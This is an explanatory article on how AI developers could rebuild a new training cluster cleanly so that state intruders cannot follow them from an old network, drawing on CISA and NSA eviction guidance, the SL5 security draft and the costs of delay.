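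The most detailed public instructions for removing a capable spy were written after the SolarWinds attack. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* first sets the scope of the clean-up. It defines a network as all the machines that shared either trust or any account credentials with the compromised software, regardless of how they were cabled or who owned the building. By that definition, a new training cluster that accepts logins from the old sign-on system belongs to the old network, even if it is at a different site.

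The SL5 draft and CISA's guidance together suggest six conditions for a clean rebuild. The table lists the access each condition removes and the burden it would probably place on researchers.

| Condition | Access it removes | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sign-on system with its own keys | Forged logins and control of the old identity provider | A second login and new requests for permissions |
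| New credentials for every person and program | Stolen passwords, forgotten service accounts and leaked keys | Jobs that fail until somebody restores their access |
| Software images built from verified sources | Malware in old images and altered components | Waits for new libraries |
| Checked hardware and fresh firmware | Implants and altered firmware | A later opening, then very little |
| Administration from separate devices | Infected laptops and home computers | Slower help from administrators |
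| Controlled transfer of data and code | Malicious code, poisoned data and secrets stored in code | A wait at each transfer |

A separate sign-on system comes first because an intruder who controls the old one can undo everything else. CISA told agencies to reset the key that protects logins across a Windows network, and to do so twice because Windows still accepts the previous key after one reset. It also advised them to avoid letting one system accept another's logins where possible. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, are moving toward one set of access rules for all their clouds, so for a clean rebuild each would have to exempt the cluster that holds its best weights.

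CISA's list of credentials to replace includes every user's password, every service account and the shared keys that network devices use with one another. Agencies also had to remove any second sign-in factor they couldn't account for, since an intruder may have registered it. If an agency couldn't show that all activity on its credentials was innocent, it had to assume that the intruder had the most powerful ones stored on the affected server. A new cluster accepts none of the old credentials, so the developer doesn't need to find out which are safe, but still has to make sure that nobody copies an old key across.

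Software images and firmware need to come from a source the intruder has never controlled. CISA told agencies to reinstall any machine the intruder had altered and to put clean firmware on network devices if possible. The SL5 draft includes the option for a developer to write its own components when it can't trust the supplier, but this would take far too long for most of a training stack.

Network equipment is easy to overlook in a new building. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 12 other countries also signed, describes intruders who alter routers to keep their access and add their own keys to return later. The intruders also use trusted connections between companies to move between networks. A private link between a cloud provider and a developer's office is one such connection, so clean servers at one end don't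 make it safe.

Separate devices for administrators are probably the best value of the six. CISA wanted administrators to do their most sensitive work on computers used for nothing else. Only a small part of the staff would need one. Such a computer would also have protected the LastPass engineer's master password if the engineer had opened the work vault only there.

None of these documents estimates how many working hours a developer would lose to a clean rebuild, but made-up numbers illustrate how most of them could go to waiting for checks on code and data. Suppose 300 researchers each spend an hour collecting a new account and asking for their permissions again, which takes 300 hours in total. If the checks then make each of them wait half an hour a day for 100 working days, the developer loses another 15,000 hours.

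The measures a developer takes once, before the cluster opens, remove most of the access an intruder could inherit. The daily checks mainly prevent new break-ins, so a developer in a hurry could make them lighter for work that never touches the weights. A clean rebuild is also much less demanding than SL5 because it doesn't need an air gap or a shielded building, but on its own it wouldn't keep a state from breaking in again.

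### How a partial clean-up can fail

If a developer closes one of an intruder's accounts, the intruder may notice and use another to create a third. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts have warned that hasty fixes can alert an intruder in this way, according to Tech Monitor. The 2025 advisory on Chinese intruders likewise recommends that companies learn everything the intruder can reach before responding visibly, NE Herald reports.

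Suppose an intruder has four accounts and the developer closes one a week. The first closure alerts him, and in each of the three weeks between then and the last closure, he has a 50 percent chance of creating a foothold the developer doesn't know about. The chance that he still has access at the end is 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88 percent. If the developer had closed all four accounts on the same day, the intruder would have lost access unless he had a fifth account.

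The order of the steps matters too. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, recommends that an organization contain the attack, regain control of the core of its systems and then remove the remaining ways back in. It can then rebuild from the part it trusts. If it begins with the outer machines, an intruder who still controls the core can infect them again. Jermaine Roebuck of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told MeriTalk that organizations have struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in order. CISA released a free tool in July 2025 to help them plan these steps.

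Quiet preparation suits a company that is losing emails to a spy, but it is riskier when the intruder wants a single file, such as the model weights. If a developer spends 30 days tracing the intruder's accounts, and he has a 1 percent chance each day of getting the weights out, he has a 26 percent chance of succeeding in that time. Few developers would accept that risk near the end of a training run. They could cut off access to the weights at once and investigate the rest quietly, although this might also alert him.

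A planned move could ease this problem. Staff expect their accounts to change when a new cluster opens, so an intruder who loses his access at the same time has less reason to suspect he has been found. The developer can also build the new environment while the old one keeps running, whereas CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) warned leaders that evicting the intruders would mean disconnecting their networks from the internet for several days. The developer loses some of the advantage of a planned move if it discusses the details on the old network. UKAuthority reports that the British guidance lists discussing the response on the affected network as a common mistake.

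Most moves are closer to a staged clean-up than to a clean rebuild, because researchers use the old and new clusters side by side for months and want to copy files between them. To keep an intruder from getting into the new cluster during that time, the developer could finish the new sign-on system before connecting anything else, and allow files to move only one way, through a checked transfer point.

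Even a complete eviction needs close monitoring afterwards. CISA gave agencies 60 days to tighten control of administrators' accounts after reconnecting to the internet. It also told them to stay alert for longer because the SolarWinds intruders had shown "extreme patience", as Alder reported in The HIPAA Journal. A new cluster would need the same monitoring during its first weeks, when its engineers are busiest with other problems.

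### Whether developers will accept the delay

Thiergart and colleagues make the strongest case for using new sites to improve security. They argue that a developer can't add shielded rooms, protected chips or vetted staff at short notice, so it has to start work on them years before it needs them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice to any developer that may need the highest security levels. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program to develop the hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings, partly because the threat comes from other states. The argument for starting early is convincing for walls and chips, which are very hard to change later. It is weaker for accounts and keys, which a developer can replace at any time, though replacing them is easiest during a move, when nothing on the new cluster depends on the old accounts and keys yet.

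The main objection is that developers in a race won't wait. Thiergart takes it seriously in her talk, although she leads the task force. She says government security clearances take too long for the industry and strict compartments would reduce productivity too much. Many of the technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would agree to move to a desert to be near a data center. She concludes that developers need new methods that let them keep their pace, and she doesn't think they should give up on SL5.

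This objection applies much more to SL5 than to a clean rebuild. Setting up new accounts, new keys and separate computers for administrators might take weeks, but a developer can do most of the work while builders are still installing machines. Companies that open a cluster in about 100 days may still see even a week's delay as expensive. If a cluster rents for $1.25 billion a month, as much as Anthropic pays SpaceX, each idle week costs roughly $290 million. A developer would do a clean rebuild only if it thought an intruder was fairly likely to be present, or if it had planned the work early enough to avoid the delay.

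As a compromise, the Task Force proposes that developers prepare the parts that take years and keep the option of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to. At the pace of recent Grok releases, a company would finish about two more models during the switch, so it would have to decide well before training the model it was worried about. The Task Force hopes developers will have this option by 2028 or 2029. In May 2025, Thiergart said they needed it within one to two years and estimated that most were only finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

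According to MATS, a research training program, the Task Force is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers. The draft thanks OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head among its contributors, though this doesn't mean they endorse it. Anthropic has gone furthest in public by setting a goal of running a few finished models in isolated environments, but that doesn't commit the company to starting every new cluster clean.

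Governments may also start to expect more of developers. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, put the SL5 draft on the agenda of a workshop on AI data centers, together with a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An SL3 standard would require less than SL5, so more developers could meet it soon. But SL3, the third of RAND's levels, is not meant to stop the state attackers most likely to follow a developer to its next cluster.

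Thiergart also proposes that governments reward developers for reaching SL4 or SL5, for instance with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Both rewards are worth most to a company planning a new site. They could offset some of the cost of delay while the developer can still change the design, but only if the conditions cover accounts and keys as well as physical security.
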